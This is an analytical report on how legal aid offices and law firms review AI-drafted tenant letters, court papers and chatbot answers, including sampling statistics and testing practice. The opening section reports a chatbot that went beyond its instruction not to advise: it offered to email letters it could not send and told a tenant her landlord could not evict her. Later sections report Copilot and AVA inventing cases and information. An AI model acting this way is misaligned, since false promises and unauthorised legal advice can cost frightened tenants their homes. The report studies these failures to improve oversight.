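The chatbot may drift into legal advice. The 2025 class instructed its chatbot to draft letters and not to advise, but such an instruction offers limited protection. The chatbot sometimes offered to email the letter to the landlord, although nobody had told it to and it couldn't send email. After the students told it not to, it made the offer less often. A tenant who accepts such an offer may spend two weeks waiting for a reply to a letter her landlord never received. She could suffer more harm if she believes a chatbot that wrongly tells her that her landlord can't evict her while he considers her request.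 A lawyer who reads only the letter will not discover either problem.

The chatbot may also collect facts that the office does not need. Hagan and Al Haider recommend that builders justify every field on an intake form before adding it. That helps less in an open-ended conversation, where a tenant may volunteer that her cousin has been living with her without the landlord's permission. The transcript will include this even though the letter won't. The office has to keep transcripts long enough to review them, but it could do so within a few days, then delete them and retain only the facts the letter needs. The lawyer should also decide how much medical detail the landlord needs, since the sample letter from 2025 named the tenant's anxiety disorder.

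Warmth was also a risk. The 2025 class called its chatbot Sofia and had it thank clients and acknowledge their difficulties. The 2026 team also began with very empathetic language, but toned it down after feedback from the field that tenants might treat the chatbot as a person or rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot now briefly acknowledges that the situation sounds difficult, then returns to the letter. It declines to give medical, legal or personal counsel. A cold chatbot is risky too, since a frightened tenant may give up. Hagan and Al Haider report no measurements of either effect and suggest testing how much warmth is right. An office could also have staff phone any tenant who keeps returning to the chat for company.

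Under the 2025 plan, the lawyer would receive a summary or transcript of the interview with each draft. A summary would be faster to read, but a model that omits the dog from the letter may also omit it from the summary, and the lawyer would see no discrepancy between them. She needs the transcript, at least until the office knows how often the summaries are wrong.

An office with many interviews could check only a chosen share of outputs, which is called sampling review. The Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a working document for Colorado's courts on AI and people without lawyers, includes the idea of having lawyers spot-check completed sessions for inaccuracies, harmful omissions and answers outside the tool's remit, with more checks on high-stakes subjects such as eviction. Spot-checks can reveal that a chatbot often gives advice, but they don't help a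 tenant whose conversation nobody reviewed. Reading every transcript seems reasonable in a pilot with 30 letters a month.

Whether the office has time for this depends on how long a letter takes now. The 2025 class assumed a lawyer needs two to three hours to write one, while the 2026 report estimates 30 to 60 minutes. If reading the transcript takes five minutes and checking the letter takes 15, the tool saves 100 to 160 minutes per letter on the earlier estimate, but only 10 to 40 on the later one.

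Even the later estimate assumes that a lawyer would otherwise have written the letter. In San Bernardino, some clients wrote their own from a template or self-help packet, and lawyers did not always have time to review these letters thoroughly. For those clients, using the AI tool with a proper review might take more of a lawyer's time but might also produce a better letter. Tenants elsewhere can use Idaho Legal Aid's *Reasonable Accommodation and Modification Forms and Packets*, which include letters to fill in and a proof-of-need letter for the doctor. A pilot should compare the chatbot with forms like these and with a lawyer's own drafting, since a tenant who writes about the dog herself does not depend on a model to include it.

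### The response period and the safeguard that ended interviews

An early version of the 2026 tool let the tenant choose how long the landlord had to respond, which the students considered an ordinary setting. In testing, distressed users demanded changes within 24 hours, and the partner pointed out that the response period is a legal matter. An unreasonable deadline might weaken the tenant's claim, so the team replaced the choice with a standard period.

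The 2025 report mentioned a lawyer adjusting the landlord's deadline to reply as an example of a light edit to a draft. That edit was a legal decision, and it would have been dropped without anyone mentioning it if the office had later let tenants send letters themselves. Before testing starts, builders could review every choice the tool offers tenants with a lawyer to identify those with legal consequences. The lawyer also needs to be able to change the standard reply period, because it won't suit every case. If a landlord has told a tenant to remove her dog by Friday, she can't wait two weeks for an answer.

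The second fault came from a safeguard inherited by the students who took over the prototype in spring 2026. This rule ended the interview when a message from the chatbot met certain conditions on length and content. It usually worked, but sometimes it ended the interview before the tenant had given all the information, which made the letter inaccurate. The students saw the inaccurate letter first and had to work backwards to find the cause.

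Hagan and Al Haider do not explain what the rule was for. If it was meant to recognise the finished letter, a long message summarising the tenant's answers might have triggered it by mistake. A safer rule would end the interview only when all required entries in the record are complete and the tenant has confirmed them. The 2025 prototype, by contrast, collected all the facts but sometimes stopped without writing a letter because the user had not asked for one.

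A lawyer who only corrects the letter protects one client but leaves a fault like this in place for the next. She should also log what was missing, so that someone can check whether several bad letters came from interviews that ended early. Making the chatbot more persistent may also help. One partner praised a chatbot for not moving on until the user gave a complete answer, a behavior its builders had considered a flaw.

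### Locked law and traced facts

The other tool was for tenants who had lost by default because they did not respond to the eviction lawsuit. Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* notes that many eviction and debt cases, perhaps most, end this way. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Motion to Set Aside (Relief from Default Judgment)* explains that a defendant with a valid reason for not responding, such as never having received notice of the case, can file a motion to set aside the default judgment. A tenant may first learn of the eviction lawsuit when the sheriff gives her a lockout date.

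The tenant supports the motion with a declaration, a written statement signed under penalty of perjury, explaining why she did not respond. A false sentence or an invented judgment in either document could destroy her credibility with the judge who decides whether she keeps her home. The students therefore used the language model only to turn her disordered account into a clear narrative. Structured questions and ordinary document software handle most of the remaining work.

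Lawyers approve fixed passages containing the citations and legal argument, and the office keeps a record of each version. The tool chooses among these passages and never writes the legal content itself. This rules out invented citations, but the tool may still choose the wrong passage, so a member of staff should confirm the choice. For example, a tenant who never received the court papers needs a different argument from one who received them while she was in hospital.

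The students also required every sentence the model writes to be traceable to something the tenant told the tool or a document she uploaded. The table below shows how this might work for a tenant who found a sheriff's notice on her door.

| Sentence in the draft | Source | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| "I learned of this case on 4 May, when I found the sheriff's notice." | Her answer and a photograph of the notice | The sentence stays |
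| "Nobody gave me the summons." | Her answer: "I never got any papers" | Staff ask whether anyone left papers with her roommate |
| "I called the court immediately." | None | The tool deletes the sentence |

The rule works well against invented facts like the phone call. It is weaker for the second sentence, which has a source but could be false if a process server handed the papers to her roommate. It also cannot detect omissions. If she said she was in hospital when her answer was due and the draft leaves that out, every sentence in the draft will still have a source. Someone has to compare the declaration with the whole interview and decide whether it gives the judge a sufficient reason to reopen the case.

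### Why the team gave the tool to staff

The team had wanted tenants to use the tool on their own, because there are too few lawyers for this kind of emergency. After red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways a system can fail, it turned the tool into one for supervised staff. Stressed users tended to over-trust polished drafts, and the team decided that a frightened tenant does not know what to check, would not recognise an invented citation, and can't tell whether her declaration meets the burden of proof.

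The evidence for over-trust is limited. In some of the tests, educated people playing tenants in a calm classroom seemed ready to accept the tool's output without checking it, even though they understood the tool. Hagan and Al Haider report no figures, and they warn that such tests do not predict how a tenant facing a lockout will behave. Real tenants may well check less because they are frightened, but they may also check some details more carefully, since a role-player has no reason to notice a wrong date in someone else's history.

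There is also evidence for staff supervision beyond those tests. *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (Leitch, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which a person without a lawyer used Microsoft Copilot for legal research and got ten cases, nine of which did not exist. The fabrications came to light during a tribunal proceeding. Locked text would have prevented that error, but the tenant still could not judge whether her reason for missing the deadline is legally sufficient. She can help most by confirming the facts, and a trained person needs to check everything else.

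Hagan and Al Haider concluded in their original report that a person can't use the system alone. In the revised report, they added "at least in the current workflow design", which leaves open the possibility of a safer public version of the system.

### Better than nothing

The team also drew up the principle that "better than nothing" is the right standard for measuring whether a tool helps people, but not for deciding whether to release it. A lack of other help may justify building the tool, but not releasing an unsupervised version when the builders can predict how it will fail.

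A hypothetical county with 100 tenants facing lockout dates shows why this is difficult. The county's legal clinic can help 20 of them and gets 12 of their cases reopened. The other 80 file nothing. A staff tool would let the clinic help 40 tenants at the same success rate. Tenants who use the tool on their own succeed a quarter of the time.

| Arrangement | Reopened by the clinic | Reopened by tenants alone | Total |
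|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Staff tool only | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| All 100 tenants use a public tool instead of the clinic | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Staff tool, plus a public tool for the 60 the clinic can't help | 24 | 15 | 39 |

Offering the public tool alone leads to more than twice as many reopened cases as having no tool. But of the 20 tenants who would have gone to the clinic, only five now succeed instead of 12, because a convenient website drew them away. People who can't get to a clinic also have free alternatives. The law library in Sacramento publishes templates for the motion, and Michigan Legal Help's *Do-It-Yourself Motion to Set Aside Default (Eviction)* helps tenants prepare the form.

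The last row of the table is the difficult one for the team's principle, because a public tool limited to people whom the clinic can't help reopens 15 more cases. Whether withholding the tool is justified depends on what happens to the other 45 tenants, whose motions fail. If they would have lost their homes anyway and the motion did them no further harm, withholding it is hard to justify. But a failed motion can do harm if the tenant swore to something false, made the judge less willing to consider a better motion, or stopped looking for a lawyer because the draft looked professional. The Colorado outline warns that a faulty filing can leave someone worse off than filing nothing, and that the people least able to spot AI errors are probably the least able to repair them. Nobody has measured how often such harm occurs with the Stanford tool, or what share of tenants would succeed alone.

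The strongest objection to the team's principle is that waiting for supervision also harms people. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, quotes the design instructor Demetrios Karis, who argues that "doing nothing is not a neutral choice" and compares withholding AI from people without lawyers to withholding life-saving medicine because of possible side effects. Markovich adds that human lawyers make mistakes, printed guides go out of date, and AI should be compared with the help people can realistically get. Some tenants have won using AI. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* relays NBC News's account of Lynn White, who lost a jury trial over her eviction, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity to find possible procedural errors and draft her papers, and won her appeal. Her case shows that unsupervised AI can help a tenant keep fighting, but NBC was reporting on people who had won, so its account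 doesn't show how many others lost.

Delay is a serious problem for a tenant with a lockout date. Government Technology's *How Tech, Court Teamed Up to Fight Evictions via Smartphone* describes a Massachusetts clinic for people appealing housing court decisions. Before the pandemic, it opened for two hours on Wednesdays. At other times, clerks could offer little more than a legal pad and a rough idea of what to write. A tenant who finds a notice on Thursday and faces a lockout on Tuesday can't wait until Wednesday for help.

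Supervision that comes too late does not remove this problem. In a proposal on the Stanford Legal Design Lab's website, AI prepares a person's papers and a lawyer reviews them with her for 20 minutes at a clinic a week later, instead of spending two hours drafting them. The proposal lists motions to set aside as a suitable use, though a week may be too long for someone days from a lockout. It projects that a four-hour clinic could serve 50 to 100 people instead of ten. If ten people now take two hours each, the clinic must have about five lawyers. They could see 60 people at 20 minutes each, but would have to cut each review to 12 minutes to see 100.

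Karis's comparison with medicine is good, but it also supports some caution. Patients usually get a new drug after trials have measured its side effects, and they take some drugs only under supervision. His objection is convincing against an office that shelves the tool until it can hire more lawyers, but it does not show that tenants should file AI-written declarations that nobody has checked.

An office could give the public only the tool's questions, forms and locked legal text. People would describe what happened in their own words, much as they already do on self-help forms. Only staff would have access to the AI-written narrative, and they would phone anyone facing a lockout within a week the same day the person used the tool. If the office can't staff those calls, a small trial comparing the public version with the plain form would be better than no test. The Colorado outline also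 warns that a trusted tool with too many hurdles will lose its users to ChatGPT, which has no legal aid staff supporting it.

### A checklist for one letter

A reviewer could use the checklist below for an accommodation letter. It is an illustration, based partly on the 2025 quality benchmarks, and so is this sample letter:

> Dear Mr. Hall,
>
> I rent apartment 12. I have arthritis and an anxiety disorder, which my doctor has confirmed. Please give me the parking space nearest the entrance, because I cannot walk far. The Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable accommodations for tenants with disabilities. Please reply within 14 days.

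The tenant began the interview by asking to keep her support dog, which Mr. Hall wants out by Friday. She has not yet spoken to her doctor.

| Check | Where the reviewer looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The letter includes every request | Saved facts and the start of the interview | Fail: no mention of the dog |
| Every fact comes from the tenant or her documents | Saved facts | Fail: her doctor has confirmed nothing |
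| The legal text matches the approved wording | The office's template | Pass |
| The landlord needs each medical detail | The lawyer's own judgment | Undecided: the lawyer adds the dog, then considers whether to name the disorder |
| The response period suits the case | Dates in the interview | Fail: 14 days is too long |
| The interview reached its end | Required entries in the saved facts | Pass |
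| The chatbot gave no advice and made no promises | The whole transcript | Fail: it told her that Mr. Hall can't evict her while he considers the letter |

The lawyer can correct the letter in a few minutes. She also has to phone the tenant about the last failure, because a tenant who believes her landlord can't evict her may ignore a summons.

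## Garfield AI: client approval and lawyer checks in a regulated firm

By summer 2026, when the Stanford tools were still prototypes, Garfield AI, an English law firm that recovers unpaid debts, had been producing AI-written letters and court papers for paying clients for about a year. Philip Young, a commercial litigator for 25 years, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, after helping his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who didn't pay. The firm takes debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process in England and Wales. The client approves every step, and at launch Young also checked all the output himself. He planned to check only a sample later, which raises the question of when that would be safe.

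### One unpaid invoice, from upload to hearing

Suppose a café company owes a decorator £2,400. She uploads her invoice and, if she has one, the contract. A language model extracts the facts, and ordinary code based on Young's knowledge of procedure controls what can happen next, as he and Long explained in the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Garfield Law* (August 2025). The code rejects claims that are too large or too old. An arbitration clause in the contract also rules a claim out, Young said in The Geek in Review's podcast *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025). The system then looks up the café at Companies House, the public register of companies, to check whether it is solvent.

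The decorator can send a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. She reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter tells the café that Garfield is an AI system, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the café still doesn't pay, Garfield drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out what the café owes and why. Garfield sends both documents to the court electronically once she approves them.

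The café may then pay, or admit the debt and ask for time. If it ignores the claim, Garfield applies for a default judgment. Young estimates that debtors defend only 2% to 5% of cases. In a defended case, Garfield helps the decorator through a compulsory telephone mediation and drafts her witness statements. It also prepares a bundle of documents for the hearing, a skeleton argument (a short outline of her case) and a note on how to behave in court. It can't speak at the hearing, so she must speak for herself or pay a barrister.

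The last column of the table applies Young's plan to concentrate on defended cases, which he has described only in outline.

| Step | Client | Lawyer at launch | Lawyer under the sampling plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts taken from the invoice | Confirms or corrects | Checks | Checks a sample |
| Chaser or letter before action | Approves | Checks | Checks a sample |
| Claim form and particulars | Approves | Checks | Checks a sample |
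| Request for default judgment | Approves | Checks | Checks a sample |
| Response to a defence or counterclaim | Approves | Checks | Concentrates here |
| Witness statements, bundle and skeleton argument | Approves | Checks | Concentrates here |

It is unclear whether Young checked documents before they were sent. He told the Law Gazette in 2025 that he was personally checking all outputs, but he described it to Legal Futures as "tracking" live claims and "watching" the documents the system had generated. Reading a bad letter after it was sent would let him repair the system, but he would have to read it beforehand to stop it from reaching the recipient.

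The firm could not sustain full review at these prices. A solicitor who spends five minutes on a £7.50 letter earns the firm £90 an hour before other costs. At that rate, a £2 chaser letter covers 80 seconds of the solicitor's time.

### What the regulator asked about

Young spent eight months answering the regulator's questions. In its announcement, the SRA said it had sought reassurance on how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and guard against conflicts of interest. A conflict could arise, for example, if a business that owed money to one Garfield client was also a client itself. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance, like every firm the SRA regulates. The SRA also mentioned greater oversight during the initial launch phase but did not say how long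 that phase would last or what results would end it.

The system may not take a step without the client's approval, and it cannot propose case law. Barring it from proposing case law is a good way to prevent fabricated citations, and probably matters little in small debt claims, which mostly depend on facts. But the model can still misread an invoice, and a client whose opponent relies on a precedent will need a human lawyer. According to Legal Era, Garfield's website says it gives no advice on the merits of a case. That leaves a gap, because the system can accept a claim that is small enough and recent enough but still likely to fail.

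The Law Gazette described the ban on case law and the need for client approval as conditions, but the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, which dates the licence to 14 March 2025, lists only general terms. The two restrictions may therefore depend on the design the SRA examined, and it is unclear whether the firm would need permission to change them.

The register also lists Young as head of both legal practice and finance, so he decides when lawyers may read less and is also responsible for what their reading costs. Nothing suggests that he has handled this badly, but the firm could ask another lawyer on the team to approve the move to sampling. Legal Futures reported that the team included four solicitors and a barrister.

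The SRA's authorisation of Garfield AI does not certify that its AI is accurate. Legal IT Insider pointed out that the SRA has regulated a law firm led by people, not its AI product. Young recalls the SRA telling him that performing as well as a reasonably competent human would be more than good enough. There is no public error rate to compare with that standard.

The SRA has since authorised LawFairy, which divides work between software and lawyers differently. In its press release, LawFairy (2026) says it uses generative AI only for its interface, while fixed, lawyer-validated rules determine the legal result. If the rules cover the whole matter, the client gets the result directly. If the matter requires interpretation or negotiation, the system escalates it by preparing a file for a traditional law firm. A third firm, Conclusive Legal, launched in November 2026 with fixed-price litigation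 that is AI-powered but "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

### What a client's approval can catch

Young compares the client's approval to the practice at his old firm, where the lawyer supplied the arguments and the client supplied the facts and so had to check them. The client's approval is a strong check on facts. Long gives the example of the system mistaking a company number on an invoice for the user's own. The decorator can see at once that the number belongs to the café, while a solicitor reading only the letter might not notice.

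She is much less able to check the law. Suppose the café replies that she finished a week late and that it lost £3,000 in sales. Garfield drafts a response that accurately mentions her promise to finish by 1 June, and she approves it because it is true. A solicitor might see that the sentence helps the café bring a counterclaim for more than her invoice. Her approval confirms the facts and authorises the firm to send the letter, but it does not check the legal consequences. The Stanford declaration team's doubts about polished drafts apply here too, and a client who badly wants her money may be particularly reluctant to question a letter demanding it.

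Approval offers more protection when the user is a lawyer. Garfield also sells its system to law firms, which send the documents on their own letterhead, and a solicitor who clicks "approve" can also judge the legal points. If Garfield counts approvals or corrections as evidence of quality, it should therefore count those from lawyers separately from those of other users.

For other clients, specific questions would probably work better than a request to approve the whole letter. The system could ask the decorator, "Did the café complain about your work before you sent the invoice?" and wait for her answer. If the café threatens a counterclaim, a solicitor should call her regardless of what she has approved, because she could end up owing money.

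The client also needs to know who else has read the draft. When the Law Gazette tried Garfield's chat in 2026, the chat replied that it was an AI legal assistant and not a lawyer. That is accurate, but a client of a regulated law firm could still reasonably assume that a solicitor checks her letters. Under sampling review, a solicitor would not check most of them.

### Has the firm moved to sampling?

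In May 2025, Young told The Geek in Review that he was checking everything "for the time being", but that this was unrealistic in the longer term and the regulator also envisaged an eventual move to sampling. Small claims use a limited range of documents, many of them templates, so he expected to measure their accuracy once he had enough data. He would then give most of his attention to defended cases. In August 2025, the host of the American Arbitration Association's podcast still introduced him as reviewing all the outputs, and Young said the firm was meeting the SRA every quarter.

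The firm does not seem to have announced since then whether sampling has begun. By June 2026, clients had started more than 600 claims and Garfield had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. These figures do not include a count of errors. No complaint against the firm appears to be public, but clients who can't judge the law may not know that they have anything to complain about.

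Press reports of Garfield's first trial make lawyers' involvement even less clear. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees on 14 May 2026 and defeated a counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. Garfield drafted four witness statements for her, and a barrister, Dominic Li, presented the case. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reported that she won "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work".

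If that is literally true, no lawyer checked the papers in the kind of case Young meant to concentrate on. But it may mean only that no lawyer drafted them. Young says she used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial, and he could still have read that work. Checking every defended case would not have been a great burden, since 2% to 5% of 600 claims is between 12 and 30.

Li had to rely on the documents, so it is encouraging that Li called them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". But the case depended on an oral agreement, so the witnesses and Li's advocacy may have mattered more than the drafting. One win is also little evidence about 600 claims, and Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* notes that the judgment is unreported.

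### What a sample of fifty can show

Suppose a firm like Garfield produces 1,000 documents a month, 20 of which (2%) contain a harmful error, and a solicitor checks 50 at random. She can expect to find one error, because 50 × 0.02 = 1. But each document has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 50 are sound is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

She never draws the same document twice. If she recognises every error she reads, she will find nothing wrong in about 35% of months. If she catches only 80% of them, that rises to about 45%.

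A sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low. If she checks 50 documents and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%, which could still mean nearly 60 documents with errors a month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the true rate is 2%, she would have to check 149 documents.

On average, 19 of the 20 bad documents are among the 950 that she doesn't read. The firm can use the sample to decide whether the system is good enough, but it should not describe the unread documents as reviewed by a lawyer.

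### Choosing the risky documents

Young's plan to concentrate on defended cases would make better use of her time. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 documents come from defended cases and eight of these contain a harmful error, while 12 of the other 960 do. A random sample of 50 would include, on average, two documents from defended cases and one document with a harmful error. If she read all 40 documents from defended cases and ten others, she could expect to see about eight with harmful errors. This would take her longer than checking a random 50, because a witness statement is harder to check than a chaser letter.

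But she can learn almost nothing about the other 950 routine letters from checking ten. If an update makes Garfield calculate interest wrongly, she may not notice for months. The firm should add a random sample of routine documents, say 60 a month, and calculate the two error rates separately. Suppose she finds eight errors in the 40 documents and one in the 60. One error in 60 suggests about 16 among the 960 routine documents. Adding the other eight gives an overall rate of about 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%, whereas pooling the two samples would give 9%.

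Undefended cases are risky too. In a defended case, the other side's lawyers and a judge will read the papers and may spot a mistake. If the café ignores the claim, perhaps nobody but the decorator will read it closely before she gets a default judgment. If the claim names the wrong company, she may have a judgment she can't enforce, and a business that owes her nothing may have a judgment against it. Even if a solicitor only samples the letters, she should probably check the defendant's name and address in every request for default judgment.

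### When to go back to full review

Before a firm starts sampling, it should decide what would make it return to full review. One possible rule is to return after a certain number of harmful errors in a random sample of 50. The table gives the chance of triggering each version of this rule, assuming the solicitor recognises every error.

| True error rate | One error is enough | Two errors are needed |
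|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 3% |
| 2% | 64% | 26% |
| 6% | 95% | 81% |

If the firm considers a 2% error rate unacceptable, waiting for two errors is too lenient, because it would miss the problem in about three months out of four. Reacting to one error will sometimes mean a month of extra work when the system is nearly always right, but that seems reasonable for court papers.

Events such as a serious error reaching the court, a new language model or a change in the court's rules should trigger a return to full review of the affected documents, whatever the sample shows. The firm should also start with full review when it takes on a new type of claim. Garfield has considered small housing disrepair claims, and a good record with unpaid invoices would be little evidence of how well it handles a tenant's claim about damp. An SRA article, *Why AI governance matters*, also warns that controls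 on AI are not "a one and done exercise".

After an error, the solicitor also has to search earlier unread documents for the same fault. As with the expungement screener, this requires a record of which version of the system produced each document. The firm should also record who checked each one, since Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of whether firms can demonstrate control of their systems.

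Full review is only possible if the firm still has enough lawyers. At ten minutes each, reviewing 50 documents a month takes a little over eight hours, and reviewing 1,000 takes 167 hours, more than one solicitor's full-time work. A firm that relied on sampling to grow won't be able to add those hours quickly, so its rule should also specify which new claims it will turn away until the lawyers have caught up.

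## Public legal chatbots: answers no person reviews first

At Garfield, the client approves every letter, and a solicitor reads at least some of them. When a chatbot on a legal aid website answers a question, nobody who knows the law sees the answer before the user does. The organisation has to rely on other safeguards. It can approve the chatbot's source material, limit the subjects it covers, test it before release and give users a way to reach a person. The organisation can also read past conversations, but by then a user may have acted on a bad answer, and staff can't warn users who didn't leave their names.

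### Too many calls in North Carolina

Legal Aid of North Carolina has about 400 employees, fewer than 200 of them lawyers, in 23 offices. At one point its hotline was receiving over 300,000 calls a year, according to Poggio's *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI* (2026). That is more than 1,500 calls per lawyer, or about six every working day. The radio station WFDD puts demand at roughly 400,000 people a year.

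In July 2024, Legal Aid of North Carolina launched LIA (Legal Information Assistant), a chatbot that answers questions on its website at any hour. People ask it about protection orders, eviction, child custody, consumer scams and courthouse addresses. In November 2025, the organization announced a new version that people can also talk to, which should help those who struggle to read or type (Legal Aid of North Carolina, 2025).

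It is hard to tell how many people use LIA because the published figures conflict. Legal Aid of North Carolina's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025), last updated in June 2025, lists over 15,000 conversations since launch and around 2,000 users a month. The November announcement gave more than 50,000 for the first year, and Poggio reports about 50,000 after only about six months. One figure may be a count of single messages and another a count of whole conversations. The difference matters for safety because, if 1% of conversations contained a harmful answer, there would be 150 such conversations out of 15,000 but 500 out of 50,000.

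None of these accounts includes an error rate, the number of users LIA referred to a lawyer, or the number of those users who got one. Legal Aid hoped LIA would divert some calls from the hotline, but a fall in calls would not show that people got the help they needed, because some may have given up.

### Approving the sources instead of the answers

To build LIA, staff turned the self-help guides on Legal Aid's website into Word documents, sorted by topic, and loaded them into software from LawDroid, a legal technology company. LIA retrieves relevant passages for each question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Staff can edit the documents without a programmer. After Hurricane Helene hit the state in autumn 2024, they added disaster relief information to LIA within days.

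Local material gives a chatbot an advantage over general ones. *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, by the nonprofit Georgia Appleseed, found that the general chatbots parents use for school discipline problems rarely cited the state's statutes. One chatbot also diagnosed a disability in a child from a few descriptions of behaviour, then drafted a letter to the school based on that diagnosis.

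But approved sources do not guarantee a safe answer. Legal Aid describes LIA's responses as built from static, expert-approved materials, but the model writes new text each time, and nobody has approved that text. Suppose a guide explains that a tenant has ten days to appeal an eviction and must pay rent to the court to stay in her home during the appeal. If LIA mentioned only the ten days, its answer would agree with the guide, but the tenant could lose her home while her appeal was pending.

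Legal Aid also intends LIA to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when its documents don't cover a question, and accepts that this will frustrate some users. The rule seems right, but it works only if the software detects the gap. Someone who owns a mobile home and rents the land under it may get an answer about renting a flat, because the words are similar enough for the software to find a passage.

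The other limit is that LIA gives general information, not advice. On its instructions page, Legal Aid of North Carolina tells users that LIA cannot answer specific questions about their case, but also that the more details they give, the better it can help. A frightened tenant will probably give the details. Keith Porcaro, a Duke law professor who audits legal chatbots, doubts that people who come to a legal aid organisation expect only information. In Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), he warns that they disclose sensitive facts, so an organisation needs good filters and good control of its data.

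### Test questions from volunteer lawyers

Lawyers at the firm K&L Gates now do much of the checking, free of charge. They write questions that users might ask in different areas of law, then compare LIA's answers with the source material to see whether they are accurate and easy to understand. The developers use the lawyers' comments to refine the tool. The lawyers also help turn user feedback into new material for LIA.

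This checking began after LIA was public. Legal Aid met K&L Gates at a Stanford summit in October 2024, three months after the launch. Legal Aid's staff, members of its client council and Vanderbilt University law students had tested early versions before the launch. By June 2025, LIA was on its eighth version.

Comparing answers with sources is a good job for volunteers, because a corporate lawyer who has never handled an eviction can still see that LIA wrote "30 days" where the guide has "ten". She is less likely to notice that the guide is out of date, so Legal Aid relies on its own practice groups to keep the documents correct.

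Lawyers may also ask clearer questions than users do. A lawyer might type, "How do I appeal an eviction judgment?" Scheree Gilchrist, Legal Aid's chief innovation officer, gives a more typical message from a user: "I'm being kicked out. What do I do?" The user could be a tenant with a letter from her landlord, a tenant whose landlord has already changed the locks, or a woman whose violent partner has ordered her to leave. LIA may give an answer that is accurate for the first situation when the user is in another, and a lawyer who compares that answer with the eviction guide will find nothing wrong. The best reference answer may be another question, such as "Who is telling you to leave, and have you received any court papers?"

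Legal Aid has thousands of real messages that its volunteers could use to test the chatbot, with names and other identifying details removed. They would need to repeat the questions after each change of language model, and Legal Aid has already switched between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### How Bay Area Legal Services tested Bailey B

Bay Area Legal Services gives free civil legal help around Tampa Bay in Florida. The developers of its chatbot, Bailey B, tested it with experienced housing lawyers, who tried to trick it, and with clients, who gave feedback, Law360 reports. LawDroid built this tool too. It covers landlord and tenant law, including repairs, deposits and notices to move out, and can ask follow-up questions. People wrote its content from scratch, mostly at the reading level of an 11-year-old, and based the topics on what callers and applicants ask about.

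Lawyers and clients are likely to find different faults in a chatbot. A housing lawyer might ask it whether a landlord who accepted half the rent after serving a notice can still evict, because she knows a careless answer would mislead. A client might show that she can't tell whether the paper on her door is a notice.

Both groups should test how the chatbot counts days. Bay Area's legal content manager told Law360 that Bailey B counts them as the law does, and that counting three days correctly can decide whether a tenant keeps her home. If the law leaves out weekends, a three-day notice served on Thursday runs out on Tuesday. A tenant who counts every day will think her time is up on Sunday, and may move out when she could still have paid. A chatbot that makes the opposite mistake could tell her to wait until it is too late. Ordinary date software is safer for counting days than a language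 model. The tests should include a notice served just before a public holiday.

Law360 does not report how many of the lawyers' tricks worked or what the developers changed as a result. The exercise therefore shows that the organisation took errors seriously, but not how many remained when it released the tool.

### Alaska's 91 questions

Alaska's courts started with a narrower subject and still had trouble. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. It was also built with LawDroid, using a grant from the NCSC, according to Thomson Reuters.

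Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant, told NBC News that the project should have taken three months but had taken well over a year and three months because getting it right required so much care. Stacey Marz, who runs the administration of Alaska's court system, said the team needed AVA to be "100% accurate", which she called really difficult with this technology. Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions* quotes both. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* reports that during testing, AVA invented information and got simple questions wrong, and most users found it annoying. The court lowered its expectations and released AVA in January 2026.

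The team had written 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. It put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then refined the system. But the full test took too long to run and mark, according to the NBC News report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026) explains that after several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 questions for continued quality control.

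At ten minutes per question, 91 questions would take about 15 hours and 15 questions would take two and a half. That saves considerable time if the team tests every small update, but a shorter list is likely to reveal fewer rare faults. If AVA gives a harmful answer to 1% of the questions people ask, and the test questions are a random selection of those, 91 questions have a 60% chance of revealing at least one harmful answer and 15 have a 14% chance, by the same arithmetic as for sampling documents at a firm like Garfield. Alaska's team chose its questions deliberately, so the 15 may have a better chance than this if the team kept the hardest ones. It would still be sensible to use the 15 after small changes and all 91 after a change of model or a major rewrite.

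LawDroid improved AVA using the answers to these 91 questions, so AVA's final score on them may be better than its performance on new ones. The court could keep 20 test questions that the developers never see. It should also ask important questions several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If AVA gets a question wrong a fifth of the time, asking it once has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, while asking it ten times has an 89% chance.

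Since the launch, the Alaska Court System has relied partly on users to check AVA. Its instructions, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, warn them that AVA may make mistakes. AVA uses only the court's own webpages and links each answer to the pages it relied on, which the court asks users to read too. Reading them can help a careful user notice a misquoted form number, but is less helpful when AVA has picked the wrong page. A user who doesn't know which procedure applies to her mother's estate may find that the page and the answer agree.

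### Violence, a lockout or a hearing tomorrow

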